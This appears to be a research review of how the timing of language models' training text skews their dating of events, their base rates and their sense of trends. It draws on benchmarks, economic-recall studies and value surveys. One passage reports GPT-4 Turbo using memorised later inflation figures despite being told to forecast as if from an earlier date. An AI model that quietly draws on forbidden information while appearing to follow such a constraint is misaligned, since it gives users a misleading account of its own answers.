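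The answer key may have inflated scores for the middle years. Where Wikidata had no entry for a year, Park and colleagues carried the previous answer forward. In their example, Ronaldo is at Manchester United in 2009 and Real Madrid in 2018, and the years between are filled with Manchester United. He moved to Madrid in 2009, so a key built this way would mark "Manchester United" right and "Real Madrid" wrong for those years.

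These tests cover short, recent periods. *TiEBe* (2025) tests how well nine models recall notable events from 2015 to 2025, country by country. *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, covers the longest period. Its questions come from Seshat, a databank in which historians and research assistants have coded facts about more than 600 past societies, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. Each question asks whether something, such as writing, was present or absent in a society at a given time, or whether scholars only infer its presence or absence from indirect evidence.

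The seven models scored between 33.6% and 46% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy for each of the four answers. Random guessing would score 25%. The models generally did better on early periods than on late ones. GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.3% for 8000 to 6000 BCE, 43.8% for 1000 to 1500 CE and 38.7% for 1500 to 2000 CE. All four models with detailed results did worse on 1500 to 2000 CE than on 1000 to 1500 CE.

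This is evidence against the idea that accuracy simply rises with the volume of text about a period, because far more has been written about the last five centuries than about the Neolithic. The amount of text per fact may matter more than the total. Writers on the Neolithic return to the same few sites and conclusions, while the literature on recent centuries covers far more facts. The early questions may also be easier, since one can guess that a village in 7000 BCE had no courts without having read about it.

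The earliest scores also need care because chance accuracy was probably higher than 25% for at least one early period. Two of the four models reported in detail scored exactly 33.3% for 10,000 to 8000 BCE, which is what a model gets by always giving the same answer if only three of the four answers occur in that period. Other early periods may have the same problem. The drop after 1500 doesn't depend on this, but it isn't evidence about the web era, since most of the data end around 1850.

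In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Polish school-leaving exams in history from 2023, 2024 and 2025. Every model outscored nearly all human candidates. Scores were close to the maximum on antiquity and varied most on the twentieth century, especially on Poland under communism. Some models named the right people or ideas but placed them in the wrong period. When asked which of three documents was written first, most models recognized the documents but failed to put them in order.

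The exam's modern questions are also its most local ones, so the results can't separate the effect of a period's age from the effect of how much a model has read about Poland. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026), a review of five history tests, found that scores collapse when questions can't have been in the training data, when they cover the whole world, or when they require open-ended answers. A higher score for one period is evidence about how much text on that period was in the training data only if the questions for each period are equally hard, and none of these tests was designed to ensure that.

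### Calibration by period

An uncertain date does less harm if the model says that it is uncertain. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. To measure this for a period p, researchers can sort the answers about that period into bins by stated confidence and compute

ECE(p) = Σ (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over the bins b,

where n_b is the number of answers in a bin and n is the number for the whole period. ECE stands for expected calibration error, and zero is perfect.

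Measuring calibration over all periods at once can hide large errors. Suppose a model states 75% confidence in its dates for 100 events from before 1900 and 100 from after 2000, and gets 55 of the old ones and 95 of the new ones right. Its overall accuracy is 75%, so it looks perfectly calibrated, but it is overconfident by 20 points about the old events and underconfident by 20 points about the new ones. Uneven training text might produce this kind of failure if a model learned how sure to sound mostly from questions about well-covered years.

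None of the studies described here measures calibration separately by period. Underwood and colleagues come close by reporting Brier scores, the average squared gap between a model's probabilities and the correct answers, where lower is better. The scores ranged from 0.157 for talkie to 0.163 for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, but each score covers all of 1831 to 1930 and reflects the probabilities a model gives to candidate passages, not its confidence about dates. Wallat and colleagues showed that a model's consistency across rewordings of a question helps predict whether its answer is right, so consistency could stand in for stated confidence. They didn't check whether this works equally well for old and recent facts.

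Researchers could test how well models date events from different periods with the database described in *HistoryBankQA* (2025). It contains more than 10 million historical events from Wikipedia in ten languages and was built partly because earlier tests concentrated on contemporary events. Researchers could draw the same number of events from each decade and group them by how often they appear in an open corpus such as OLMo 2's, so that obscure events from 1850 are compared with equally obscure ones from 2010. They would then ask the model for the year of each event and a 90% confidence range. The signed errors for each decade would show whether the model tends to guess too early or too late, and if it is well calibrated, about 90% of the ranges would contain the true year.

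Researchers could calculate a base model's range for a date from its token probabilities, without asking for one. OLMo 2 splits a year into its first three digits and its last digit, so the probability it gives to 1987 is the probability of "198" multiplied by the probability of "7" after it. Doing this for every year gives a full probability distribution for an event's date. Two hundred events per decade would be enough to estimate, to within about four percentage points, how often the model's 90% ranges contain the true year.

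## Base rates learned from unevenly dated text

A model could correctly date every flood and plane crash in its training text and still misjudge how often they happen. One accurate page can date an event, but a base rate also requires a population and a period, and people who ask for a base rate often leave out the period.

The number of people terrorism kills each year in the United States depends heavily on which years are counted. It killed 16 people there in 2023, or about one in every 21 million residents, according to Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025). The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000, which adds about 130 deaths a year to the average for 2001 to 2023. A model that gives an annual figure when the question names no years has to use one period or blend several, and its training text may determine which.

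### Reporting bias and the skewed window

Reporting bias distorts a rate when writers cover some kinds of event more than their frequency warrants. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) illustrates this with an example from Gordon and Van Durme (2013): news text mentions plane crashes far more often than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common. A skewed window is a different error, which arises when a rate has changed and most of the text covers only some of the years. Even if writers covered each year's events in proportion to their frequency, the average would be wrong because some years would count for too much.

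Let r(t) be the number of events in year t, and let w(t) be the share of the relevant training text whose subject date is year t, so that the shares add up to 1. A model that blended the years in proportion to their text would arrive at

estimated rate = Σ w(t) r(t),

whereas the true average over T years is (1/T) Σ r(t).

In an invented example, a kind of chemical plant accident happened six times in 30 years (0.20 a year) and then once in the next 25 (0.04 a year). The true average is seven in 55 years, or 0.127 a year. If 90% of the text is about the recent period, a model that weights each rate by its share of the text would estimate 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.056 a year, or one accident every 18 years instead of every eight. If the rate is assumed to be steady, the chance of at least one accident in the next decade is 43% using the model's estimate and 72% using the true average.

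The error runs the other way when the recent period was the eventful one. With the two rates swapped, the true average is 0.113 and the estimate is 0.184, which is 63% too high. For any two periods,

estimate − true average = (w − s)(r_recent − r_early),

where w is the recent period's share of the text and s is its share of the years, here 25/55 or 0.45. The error is zero if either bracket is zero. A corpus can therefore lean heavily toward recent years and do no harm to the estimate of a rate that has stayed the same.

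How good an estimate 0.056 is also depends on its use. Predicting next year's accidents requires the present rate. If stricter safety rules reduced accidents, that rate is 0.04, and the skewed estimate is closer to it than the 55-year average of 0.127 is. But there were only seven accidents. Even if the rate had never changed, there would be about a 10% chance that at most one of them fell in the latest 25 years. The recent drop may have been luck, in which case 0.127 is the better estimate. A forecaster needs the figures for both periods to weigh these explanations, and a single blended rate doesn't provide them.

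Reporting bias can also hide a skewed window. Suppose writers gave these accidents 2.3 times the text they warranted, in every year. The estimate would rise from 0.056 to about 0.13, and the model would look accurate by coincidence. To tell the two errors apart, a tester could use some events whose rates fell and others whose rates rose. Constant overcoverage raises both kinds of estimate, while a window skewed toward recent years lowers the estimates for falling rates and raises those for rising ones. The tester could also solve the formula for the weight that an estimate implies,

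w = (estimate − r_early) / (r_recent − r_early),

and check whether it matches the recent period's share of the corpus.

### Does text frequency differ from event frequency?

The argument that models misjudge base rates has three premises: events appear in text at different frequencies than in the world, models estimate rates from the text, and nothing in the corpus corrects those estimates. None of these premises is about dates. The argument applies to the uneven spread of text over time only if some periods have more text than others, as they do in web corpora, and the rate in question differed between those periods.

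News coverage of causes of death doesn't match how many people die from each. Our World in Data compared causes' shares of US deaths in 2023 with their shares of coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and on the Fox News website. It included the 12 leading causes of death, plus drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage. In the *Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. The three outlets differed little, so reading across the political spectrum wouldn't correct the imbalance.

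Writers also leave out what everyone already knows. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that likely events are underrepresented in text and unlikely ones overrepresented, because people see no need to state the ordinary. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention color less often for objects that have one typical color than for objects that come in several. Writers may also misjudge how common things are. *CogBias* (2026) cites 1982 work by Slovic and colleagues in which people overestimated how common memorable hazards such as plane crashes and homicides were.

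These figures probably exaggerate the distortion in a pretraining corpus, which also contains medical papers, patient leaflets and encyclopedia entries that discuss heart disease at length. The news comparison covers only 2023, so it measures reporting bias but can't show whether some periods are more distorted than others.

### Do models absorb text frequency?

In theory, language models should learn base rates that reflect the uneven dates of their training text, since training pulls a model's probabilities toward the proportions in that text. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points to evidence that models often capture the statistics of short word sequences, particularly early in training.

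The most direct test comes from medicine. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for racial, ethnic and gender groups in the Pile. They then measured the probability that models trained only on that corpus assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [Demographic Group] in America". The models came from the Pythia family and from Mamba, which has a different internal design. For each disease, they ranked the groups by these probabilities and compared the result with the ranking by text counts and, for 15 diseases with usable official data, the ranking by actual US prevalence. The models' rankings followed the text counts, whatever the size or design of the model, and differed substantially from the real prevalences.

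The comparison with real prevalence is weaker than it looks because the sentences concern which group most patients belong to, while the official figures give the age-adjusted rate within each group. A large group with a low rate can supply most of the patients, so even a model with perfect knowledge could rank the groups differently from the official figures. The text counts are also rough, because the software the researchers tried for distinguishing "white" as a racial term from "white blood cells" was too slow for a corpus of that size. The agreement between models and corpus is better supported, but it concerns general text frequency, and Chen and colleagues didn't separate the counts by date.

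Larger models may depart further from the frequencies in their training text. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that small models such as GPT-2 amplified reporting bias about colors. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colors of objects. They concluded that very large models can overcome reporting bias that comes from which words occur close together. The Pythia and Mamba models are far smaller than GPT-3, so the medical result may not hold for the largest models. But the color result may not carry over to the medical case, because a banana's color is far easier to infer from other text than the rate of a disease in a subgroup.

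How an experimenter obtains the estimate also matters. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses the example of a coin biased toward heads. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. A model continuing the sentence "The coin landed on" should reproduce the habits of writers, who mention heads more than tails for reasons unrelated to this coin. A model predicting the next toss should name heads every time, since that guess is right most often. A model should answer 60% only when asked for the probability itself. Wagner and Abend argue that word probabilities therefore aren't estimates of how often things happen, and that a model should state such estimates explicitly.

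By that standard, the medical experiment measured what kind of sentence a model assigns high probability to, and that needn't match the rate it would give if asked. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models expressed far more concern than people do about health and moral risks, but a rating of concern isn't an estimate of frequency either, and developers may have trained the models to sound cautious.

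### Do published statistics correct the estimates?

Training corpora include official statistics, which can correct a distorted impression, but how well models use them is an open question. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) compared models' estimates with ten large US datasets on subjects such as health, drug use, jobs and arrests. The researchers obtained the estimates in two ways. In one, they asked a question such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and read off the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no". In the other, the model chose the probability from a list of ranges, such as 0 to 5%.

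A model scored 100 if its figures were statistically indistinguishable from the official ones, and 0 if they were no better than a crude rule such as giving every answer the same probability. On 75 tasks that involved one characteristic, such as age, the best models averaged 22 with the yes-or-no method and 41 when they chose a probability range. On 94 tasks that combined two to five characteristics, the averages were 17 and 33. Asking for the probability helped, as Wagner and Abend would expect, but the answers were still poor. A score of 41 on a task means the error was 59% as large as the crude rule's. On 63 of the harder tasks, a rule that gave every group the national average scored 46. If that rule had been the baseline for a score of 0, every model would have scored close to 0. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on these tasks, and newer models may do better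 still.

Models did best on questions about arrests, the census, college degrees and occupations, and for three of these four topics the agencies publish the same tables that the questions used. This suggests that published statistics correct models' impressions, though the evidence is indirect. Plečko and colleagues looked for signs that models had memorized the questions and found none. Everyday writing also makes it fairly clear who most nurses and carpenters are, so models may have learned about occupations without the tables.

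Plečko and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 web search on 11 tasks where it had scored zero, and it scored zero on all 11 again. The scoring may have hidden an improvement, however, because a model that does worse than the crude rule scores zero even if its error has fallen sharply. Additional training on samples of the survey data brought only limited gains.

A model that reasons step by step can also correct itself by counting. Asked about the chemical plant accidents, it could list the ones it knows and divide their number by the number of years. The proportions in the corpus would not affect the answer if the model recalled every accident. If thin coverage of the earlier period caused it to miss some, its estimate would still be too low. A model that recalled four of the six early accidents and the one recent one would arrive at 5/55, or 0.091, which is better than 0.056 but still below the true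 0.127. An official series of yearly counts would avoid the problem if the model knew it or could find it. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated, though better calibrated than those derived from word probabilities, and they expect reasoning to improve them.

None of these results isolates the effect of time coverage. Plečko and colleagues' questions don't name a year, and the correct answers come mostly from surveys between 2021 and 2023. A model that gave the 2012 rate of marijuana use would lose points just as if it had guessed. The agencies repeat most of the surveys every one to three years, so researchers could compare a model's answers with each past edition to see which year fits best, much as Cheng and colleagues did with old versions of Wikipedia pages. The experiments that varied the dates of training text, such as Fabre and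 colleagues' comparison of chronological and shuffled training, tested facts like the name of a head coach, not rates. The skewed window is so far a prediction about models' base rates that follows from the formula, and the experiments on reporting bias neither confirm nor refute it.

### Gapminder's questions about the world

Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that promotes the use of statistics, has tested both people and chatbots on the state of the world. Gapminder (2017) asked the public in 14 rich countries 12 questions with three options each. People averaged 2.2 correct answers, while random guessing would average four, so many people must have held the same wrong beliefs. A model that repeated what the public believes would also do worse than chance.

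The chatbots that Gapminder tested in early 2025 far outperformed people but still had some misconceptions, according to WAB's *Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, a school's teaching page. *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology*, by Zheng, Wollsén and Rosling, describes a test of 365 questions on the United Nations' development goals and other global issues, each put to the models in 108 wordings. Three AI models graded every reply as correct, wrong, very wrong or indecisive, and a grade stood if at least two agreed. *Analysis of Different LLMs (Large Language Models)*, a student project based on the published results, found that every model beat the 33% expected from guessing and that all seemed to be right at least half the time. OpenAI's o3 did best. Newer models weren't always more accurate, and Claude 4 Sonnet did worse than the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

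This is evidence against the claim that nothing corrects a model's beliefs about the world, since the public's misconceptions evidently didn't carry over in full. But the comparison with people favors the models. Gapminder chose questions that people generally get wrong, and it made the data public, so some of the answers may have been in the training text. It also left indecisive replies out of the accuracy rate, which raises the score of a model that hedges when it is unsure.

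The wording of a question could change the answer. When asked what share of the world's waste North America generates, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the correct figure, around 14%, if the prompt told it to explain its conclusion in three steps, but chose 42% if the prompt asked for text for a museum poster. The model could evidently produce the right figure, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference because the testers had set the models to give nearly the same reply every time.

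The test can't show whether the dates of the training text contributed to the remaining mistakes. Its three options are graded only by how far they are from the current figure, so a model that gave the correct share for 1990 could get the same mark as one that made up a number.

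## Whether models overestimate recent change

Zheng and colleagues graded chatbots against the current figure for each question, so their test can't reveal whether a model that knows today's poverty rate also knows how far it has fallen. An estimate of change combines two estimates, one for each period. If a model's figure is off by e₁ in the earlier period and by e₂ in the later one, with positive errors for figures that are too high, then

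error in the change = e₂ − e₁.

A model can be wrong about two periods and still right about the change between them, if both errors are the same size and in the same direction. It can also overestimate an increase when its figure for the present is exact, if its figure for the past is too low.

### Growth in coverage

A model that judged frequency by mentions would tend to see increases wherever later decades have more text. Let N be the number of events in a period and c their coverage, the average number of times the corpus mentions each one. The corpus then contains N × c mentions, and the ratio between two periods is

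(N₂ × c₂) / (N₁ × c₁) = (N₂ / N₁) × (c₂ / c₁).

Apparent growth equals real growth times growth in coverage.

Suppose that 100 factory fires happen in each of two decades, and that writers mention 10 of them in the first decade and 40 in the second, each only once. Anyone who counted mentions in the corpus would conclude that fires had quadrupled, or risen by about 15% a year, when only the coverage had grown.

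Growth in coverage can also make a decline look like an increase. If the number of fires fell from 100 to 50 while the share covered rose from 10% to 40%, mentions would double. People may make a similar mistake about crime. The Presley Center (2026) at the University of California, Riverside, notes that reported violent crime in the United States has fallen in recent years, while surveys still find that many Americans believe it is rising. The center lists how news outlets cover crime as one possible reason, along with personal experience and the visibility of notorious cases.

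The shortage of text from just before the cutoff can make events seem to have recently become rarer. Suppose the second decade ends at the model's cutoff, and coverage is 40% for its first eight years but only 20% for the last two. With ten fires a year, the corpus has four mentions for each of the first eight years and two for each of the last two, or 36 in all. Mentions still rise 3.6-fold between the decades, but they halve in the last two years. A model that relied on these counts would exaggerate the long-run increase and also wrongly infer that fires had recently become less common.

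These figures apply if a model responds to the raw number of mentions. If it responds to the share of a period's text that concerns fires, the growth in fire coverage must be divided by the growth in all text about the period. If there is three times as much text overall about the second decade as about the first, fires appear to have increased by only a third, and if there is four times as much, the false trend disappears.

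### What else could produce or hide the error

A model can learn a false trend without counting anything, because newspapers state trends outright and it can absorb a sentence such as "burglaries are soaring" whether or not it was true. Official counts can mislead too. If the police record a larger share of burglaries than they used to, the count can rise even when burglary doesn't, and a model that relied on the count would wrongly believe that burglary had risen, even if it recalled the figures perfectly.

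Fine-tuning can also change how a model describes the state of the world. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) gave eight models a psychological questionnaire on how good, safe, enticing and alive people think the world is. On average, the models scored below the mean of 5,171 adults on all four scales. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range for good, safe and alive, while the fine-tuned version scored below it. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the questions concern the world in general rather than trends. But if a chatbot describes crime as getting worse, fine-tuning might be the cause.

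Published statistics can correct a model's false belief about a trend only if the model has learned them. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, a recent model from Anthropic, on questions about all 54 African countries. The model answered 95.8% of culture questions and 97.7% of politics questions correctly, but only 26.0% of statistics questions. It scored 9.2% on questions about Nigeria's 2006 census, no better than on questions about 2024, although people had had 18 more years to write about the census. *NaijaFacts* attributes the weakness to the form in which the statistics exist, and recommends letting models look up official tables instead of giving them more pretraining. A model that hasn't learned the figures has to rely on impressions, which are more likely to reflect the amount of coverage.

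An error can also be hidden when a model has learned neither figure, because it may give a typical value for both periods, so its answers show no change.

### Recall of economic statistics

Economic series are a good test of whether a model knows how things changed, because the true figures go back decades. In the US Federal Reserve working paper *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for quarterly figures on US unemployment, consumer price inflation, real GDP growth and industrial production growth. The model has a reported cutoff of April 2024. They gave it no search tool, told it to reason step by step, and averaged ten answers for each quarter.

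The model recalled unemployment and inflation fairly accurately back to the Second World War, although its inflation figures were often 0.5 to 1 point too high before the 1990s. For GDP and industrial production, it followed booms and recessions but missed most of the quarterly swings. This is probably partly because unemployment changes slowly and inflation here means the change over four quarters, so a rough memory of the year gives nearly the right answer, whereas quarterly growth can change sharply from one quarter to the next.

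The table shows the errors for selected decades, in percentage points of annualized growth. The typical error is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. A positive average error means the model's figures were too high (the paper uses the opposite sign).

| Decade | GDP growth: typical error | GDP growth: average error | Industrial production growth: typical error | Industrial production growth: average error |
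|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 4.37 | +2.66 | 14.66 | −0.65 |
| 1950s | 3.68 | +0.53 | 13.45 | −3.95 |
| 1970s | 3.54 | −0.01 | 7.59 | −2.02 |
| 1990s | 1.12 | +0.38 | 3.74 | −2.33 |
| 2000s | 1.28 | +0.37 | 2.77 | +0.51 |
| 2010s | 1.07 | +0.24 | 2.60 | +0.82 |

Typical errors for unemployment and inflation shrank too, from 0.67 and 1.41 points in the 1940s to 0.07 and 0.15 in the 2010s. One possible reason is the scarcity of text from before the internet, but Crane and colleagues caution that the economy was also more volatile before the mid-1980s. If the model in effect averages several neighboring quarters, its errors will be larger when growth is erratic, even if it learned the data for every decade equally well. Dividing each decade's error by the variability of the true series would help separate the two explanations.

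The errors grew again close to the cutoff. For most of the series, they roughly doubled over the preceding year on a rolling six-quarter measure. Crane and colleagues suggest the shortage of recent text as a possible cause, but note that the sample is small.

#### What the errors imply about change

Industrial production only partly fits the claim that models exaggerate recent developments, because the model overestimated recent growth but underestimated how much growth had changed. US industrial production grew much faster in the 1990s than in the 2010s, and the model missed much of this slowdown. Its average error was −2.33 points in the 1990s and +0.82 in the 2010s, so it underestimated the slowdown by 3.15 points. A model that gave a typical growth rate for every quarter would make the same errors, too low in fast decades and too high in slow ones. That is a plausible explanation here,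 since the model picked up almost none of the quarterly variation.

The results for GDP don't support the claim. The model overestimated growth by 0.32 points in the 1980s and 0.24 in the 2010s, so its estimate of the change between those decades was off by only 0.08. Because the errors are in the same direction, compounding the model's figures from 1980 to 2019 would make the economy about 14% too large. But the model overestimated growth by even more in the 1950s and 1960s, so the error isn't specific to recent decades.

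If the model averages neighboring quarters, it will understate short-run change and leave long-run change nearly intact. Suppose growth in five successive quarters is 3%, 3%, −3%, 3% and 3%. A model that averaged each quarter with the ones before and after it would give 1% for each of the middle three, so a six-point drop would appear as a two-point drop that begins a quarter early.

Such averaging uses later data, and Crane and colleagues designed a test for it. They asked for the first published GDP figure for each quarter and told the model to use nothing from later quarters. Write y(t) for the published growth in quarter t and ŷ(t) for the model's estimate. The model's error is

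ε(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t),

and the surprise in the next quarter is

ω(t+1) = y(t+1) − f(t+1),

where f(t+1) is the forecast that a panel of professional economists made during quarter t. Nobody in quarter t could have known the surprise, so a model that followed the instruction should make errors unrelated to it.

A direct comparison found no relationship, but one appeared when the researchers controlled for the quarter's own growth, growth in the two quarters before it, and the economists' forecast. For 1960 to 1989, each point of surprise was associated with an estimate 0.27 points higher for the quarter before. For 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, the figure was 0.16. Over the whole period including 2020, the relationship was not significant even with these controls. The researchers consider the evidence preliminary because the test assumes that the economists had used all the information available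 at the time. A relationship that appears only after adding controls is also less convincing than one visible in the raw data.

#### Revised figures and release dates

Statistical agencies publish an early figure for GDP growth and then revise it, sometimes for years. When Crane and colleagues asked a language model for the final figures for 1980 to 2019, its answers best matched a blend of 59% final figure and 41% first figure. When they asked for the first figures, the blend was 66% first and 34% final. The training text gives both values for the same quarter and often doesn't indicate when each was current. In the 2010s, the model's typical error was 0.55 points for first figures and 1.07 for final ones, which may be because online news concentrates on the first release. If a model's figures lean toward first releases for recent quarters and toward final ones for older quarters, some of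 the apparent change in growth comes from revisions.

The researchers also tested whether the model knew when each figure came out. For every day of a 60-week period from January 2014, they asked which month's figures were the latest available for 13 monthly indicators. On 20.2% of days, more than half of the answers for at least one indicator named a month whose figures hadn't come out yet. No single indicator had this problem on more than 7% of days, but the days differed between indicators. The opposite mistake, naming an old release when a newer one was available, was more common. Telling the model to name the newer release whenever it was at least 51% sure improved its answers on construction spending but made them worse on inflation. Errors of a few days matter to someone who wants a forecast as if from a past date, but they barely affect beliefs about change over decades.

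### Forecasts and current estimates

A model that exaggerated recent change might also expect the change to continue. In *ChatMacro*, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco paper, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, did nearly the opposite. They asked it every hour from May 13, 2024 to June 30, 2025 to forecast US inflation for the current month and the next 12. The model couldn't search the web. They also asked it for forecasts as if made on each day between January 2019 and April 2024, a period much of which its training text covered.

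The researchers compared the model's inflation estimates for the current month with those the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland publishes daily before the official figure comes out. They used April 2023 as the model's cutoff, although OpenAI's documentation also gives December 2023. The model's average squared error was 2.2 times the Cleveland bank's for months up to April 2023, 12.8 times for the next 12 months, and 7.3 times in the real-time test. The model's own squared error was smallest in the real-time test, at 0.080 compared with 0.217 before the cutoff, because inflation had become much steadier. But in that test it got the direction of the monthly change wrong 54% of the time, compared with 24% before the cutoff.

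The real-time forecasts were also stale. They started at about the same level and followed nearly the same path over the next 12 months, regardless of when the model made them. In its forecasts for earlier dates, inflation returned to normal, rising from its low in 2020 and falling from its highs in 2021 to 2023. Neither pattern suggests that the model projects recent change into the future.

Some of the accuracy before the cutoff came from memory. When the model was asked to forecast May 2022 inflation as if it were May 2021, 17.5% of its answers were 8.6%, very close to the true 8.53%. Inflation hadn't exceeded 5% in the ten years before May 2021, so a forecaster at the time would have been very unlikely to choose that number. In these cases, the model evidently didn't follow the instruction to ignore later information.

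A model without access to the news has no information about events after its cutoff, so its outdated answers about the present are little evidence of what it believes about the past. Newer models with web search are much better at estimating current conditions. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four of them estimate 16 US indicators every hour before the official releases, from December 2025 to early May 2026. They scored each model by how well its departures from the consensus of professional economists predicted the stock market's reaction to each release, with zero meaning that it matched the consensus. GPT-5 tied with the consensus at 0.004, and the other three scored somewhat lower. Consumer prices, a second price index and retail sales accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall.

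Estimates could change when models had access to search. GPT-5's estimate of inflation for March 2026 stayed at about 2.7% until April 8, then rose to about 3% within hours. That same day, a report showed falling gasoline stocks, and newly released minutes of a Federal Reserve meeting warned of higher inflation. GPT-4 Turbo's forecasts had hardly moved in over a year, though the two models differ in more than access to search. When the San Francisco researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo search results, its forecasts moved more but didn't necessarily become more accurate.

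Zhao and Zhang's team did find a form of exaggeration in a follow-up test in July and August 2026. They measured how far Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates departed from economists' consensus, in units of each indicator's usual surprise. The model's estimates departed by 0.97 on average, compared with 0.62 for the official figures, and got the direction right 38% of the time. A system in which one copy of the same model did research and another checked it departed by 0.26, got the direction right 54% of the time and slightly beat the consensus. Both setups used the same trained model, so the exaggeration depended on how the researchers used it. The test also measured departures from economists' expectations, not beliefs about how the economy has changed.

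### Surveys of changing values

Researchers have tested models' beliefs about long-run trends most directly on social values. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries the same questions every few years. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared its results for 40 countries, from about 1999 to 2023, with four recent models' predictions of how people in each country would have answered. The paper combined ten questions into two scores, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with economic and physical security to a concern with self-expression. The scores give each country a position on a map for every survey, so its movement can be compared with the movement in a model's answers.

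The models usually got the direction of a country's change roughly right but underestimated how far it moved. The table gives the median estimated distance as a share of the real one, first for ten countries that moved steadily in one direction and then for all 36 that moved appreciably. To measure the lag, the researchers asked the models about each country without naming a year and found which past survey the answer most resembled.

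| Model | Share of real change, 10 steady countries | Share of real change, 36 countries | Average lag behind latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 7.0 years |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 6.0 years |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.56 | 0.82 | 4.5 years |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.68 | 0.90 | 4.7 years |

The shortfall across all 36 countries was statistically significant only for Claude and GPT. Six countries, including Japan and India, changed direction sharply during the period, but the models turned at the right time and moved at least half as far as the country had in only four of the 24 combinations of country and model. For the four countries that hardly changed, every model showed 16 to 75% more movement than the surveys did.

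Some of these gaps may come from the study's design. Daryani and colleagues sorted countries by how much they had changed in the surveys, and some of that change is survey error. Countries that seem to have changed a lot will on average have changed somewhat less than the surveys show, and countries that seem stable will have changed somewhat more. Even a model that gave the true values would therefore appear to understate large changes and overstate small ones. Random errors can only lengthen the lag, too, because an answer can't match a survey later than the latest one.

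If the lag is real, it could explain much of the shortfall. For most of these countries, the first and last surveys are about 12 to 20 years apart. A model whose information about the present is five years out of date would miss between a quarter and two fifths of a steady change, even if it had the starting point exactly right. A shortage of recent text would produce this kind of shortfall. But the study didn't examine training data, and adding the year of the latest survey to the question hardly changed the models' answers.

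Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, tested smaller units of change with a larger set of data. They collected 10,360 pairs of survey results, each for one question in one country in an earlier and a later year, covering 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. Six models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, estimated what percentage of people chose each answer in each year. To measure change, the researchers used a distance that takes account of the order of the answers. For a question with K ordered answers, it is

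W = [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ |F_new(k) − F_old(k)|, summed over k from 1 to K − 1,

where F(k) is the share of people who chose answer k or an earlier one. For example, surveys in Bangladesh asked whether army rule was a very good, fairly good, fairly bad or very bad way to govern. Between 1996 and 2018, the cumulative shares rose from 1.0%, 6.8% and 29.9% to 13.1%, 39.0% and 61.2%. The differences add up to 75.6 points, and dividing by three gives W = 0.252. The researchers class anything above 0.20 as a very strong shift.

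All six models underestimated the real shifts, and they captured a smaller share of large shifts than of small ones. They did so even though the researchers left out pairs for which a model gave identical answers for both years, which made up 10% to 56% of the pairs with a real shift. When the researchers asked without naming a year, the newest survey was the closest match in only 46 to 48% of cases. The models got the direction of change right in 82 to 94% of larger shifts on family life, but about half the time on democracy and social inequality.

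However, the models predicted a noticeable change in 30 to 36% of the cases where public opinion had hardly changed. Of the results from these tests, this is the most similar to the factory fires, because the models reported change where there was almost none. Growth in coverage may not be the cause, because a model that makes independent errors in its estimates for two years will also show a difference between them.

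A test by another group seems to contradict the lag. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models' opinions best match the latest round of the World Values Survey. Daryani and colleagues found the same when they averaged over countries, and the lag appeared only when they looked for each country's closest survey. The 2025 paper suggests two reasons for the match but doesn't test them. The people who rate answers during fine-tuning are alive today, and the internet has made recent opinions easier to collect.

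### Crime, poverty, disasters and technology

The survey tests are weak evidence about the coverage argument because they ask about values, and the argument applies best to events that writers report one by one, such as crimes, disasters and inventions. None of these studies asked models how the numbers of such events had changed. Gapminder's test covers poverty, but it doesn't measure beliefs about change either. No study described here altered the training text to see whether beliefs about trends changed too, so none shows that the training text caused an error about change.

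Researchers could test the argument without training a model. They would choose subjects with reliable statistics for two decades, count the mentions of each in an open corpus such as OLMo 2's, and ask the base model for both figures. For each subject, they would then fit

ln(model's growth / real growth) = a + b × ln(growth in coverage),

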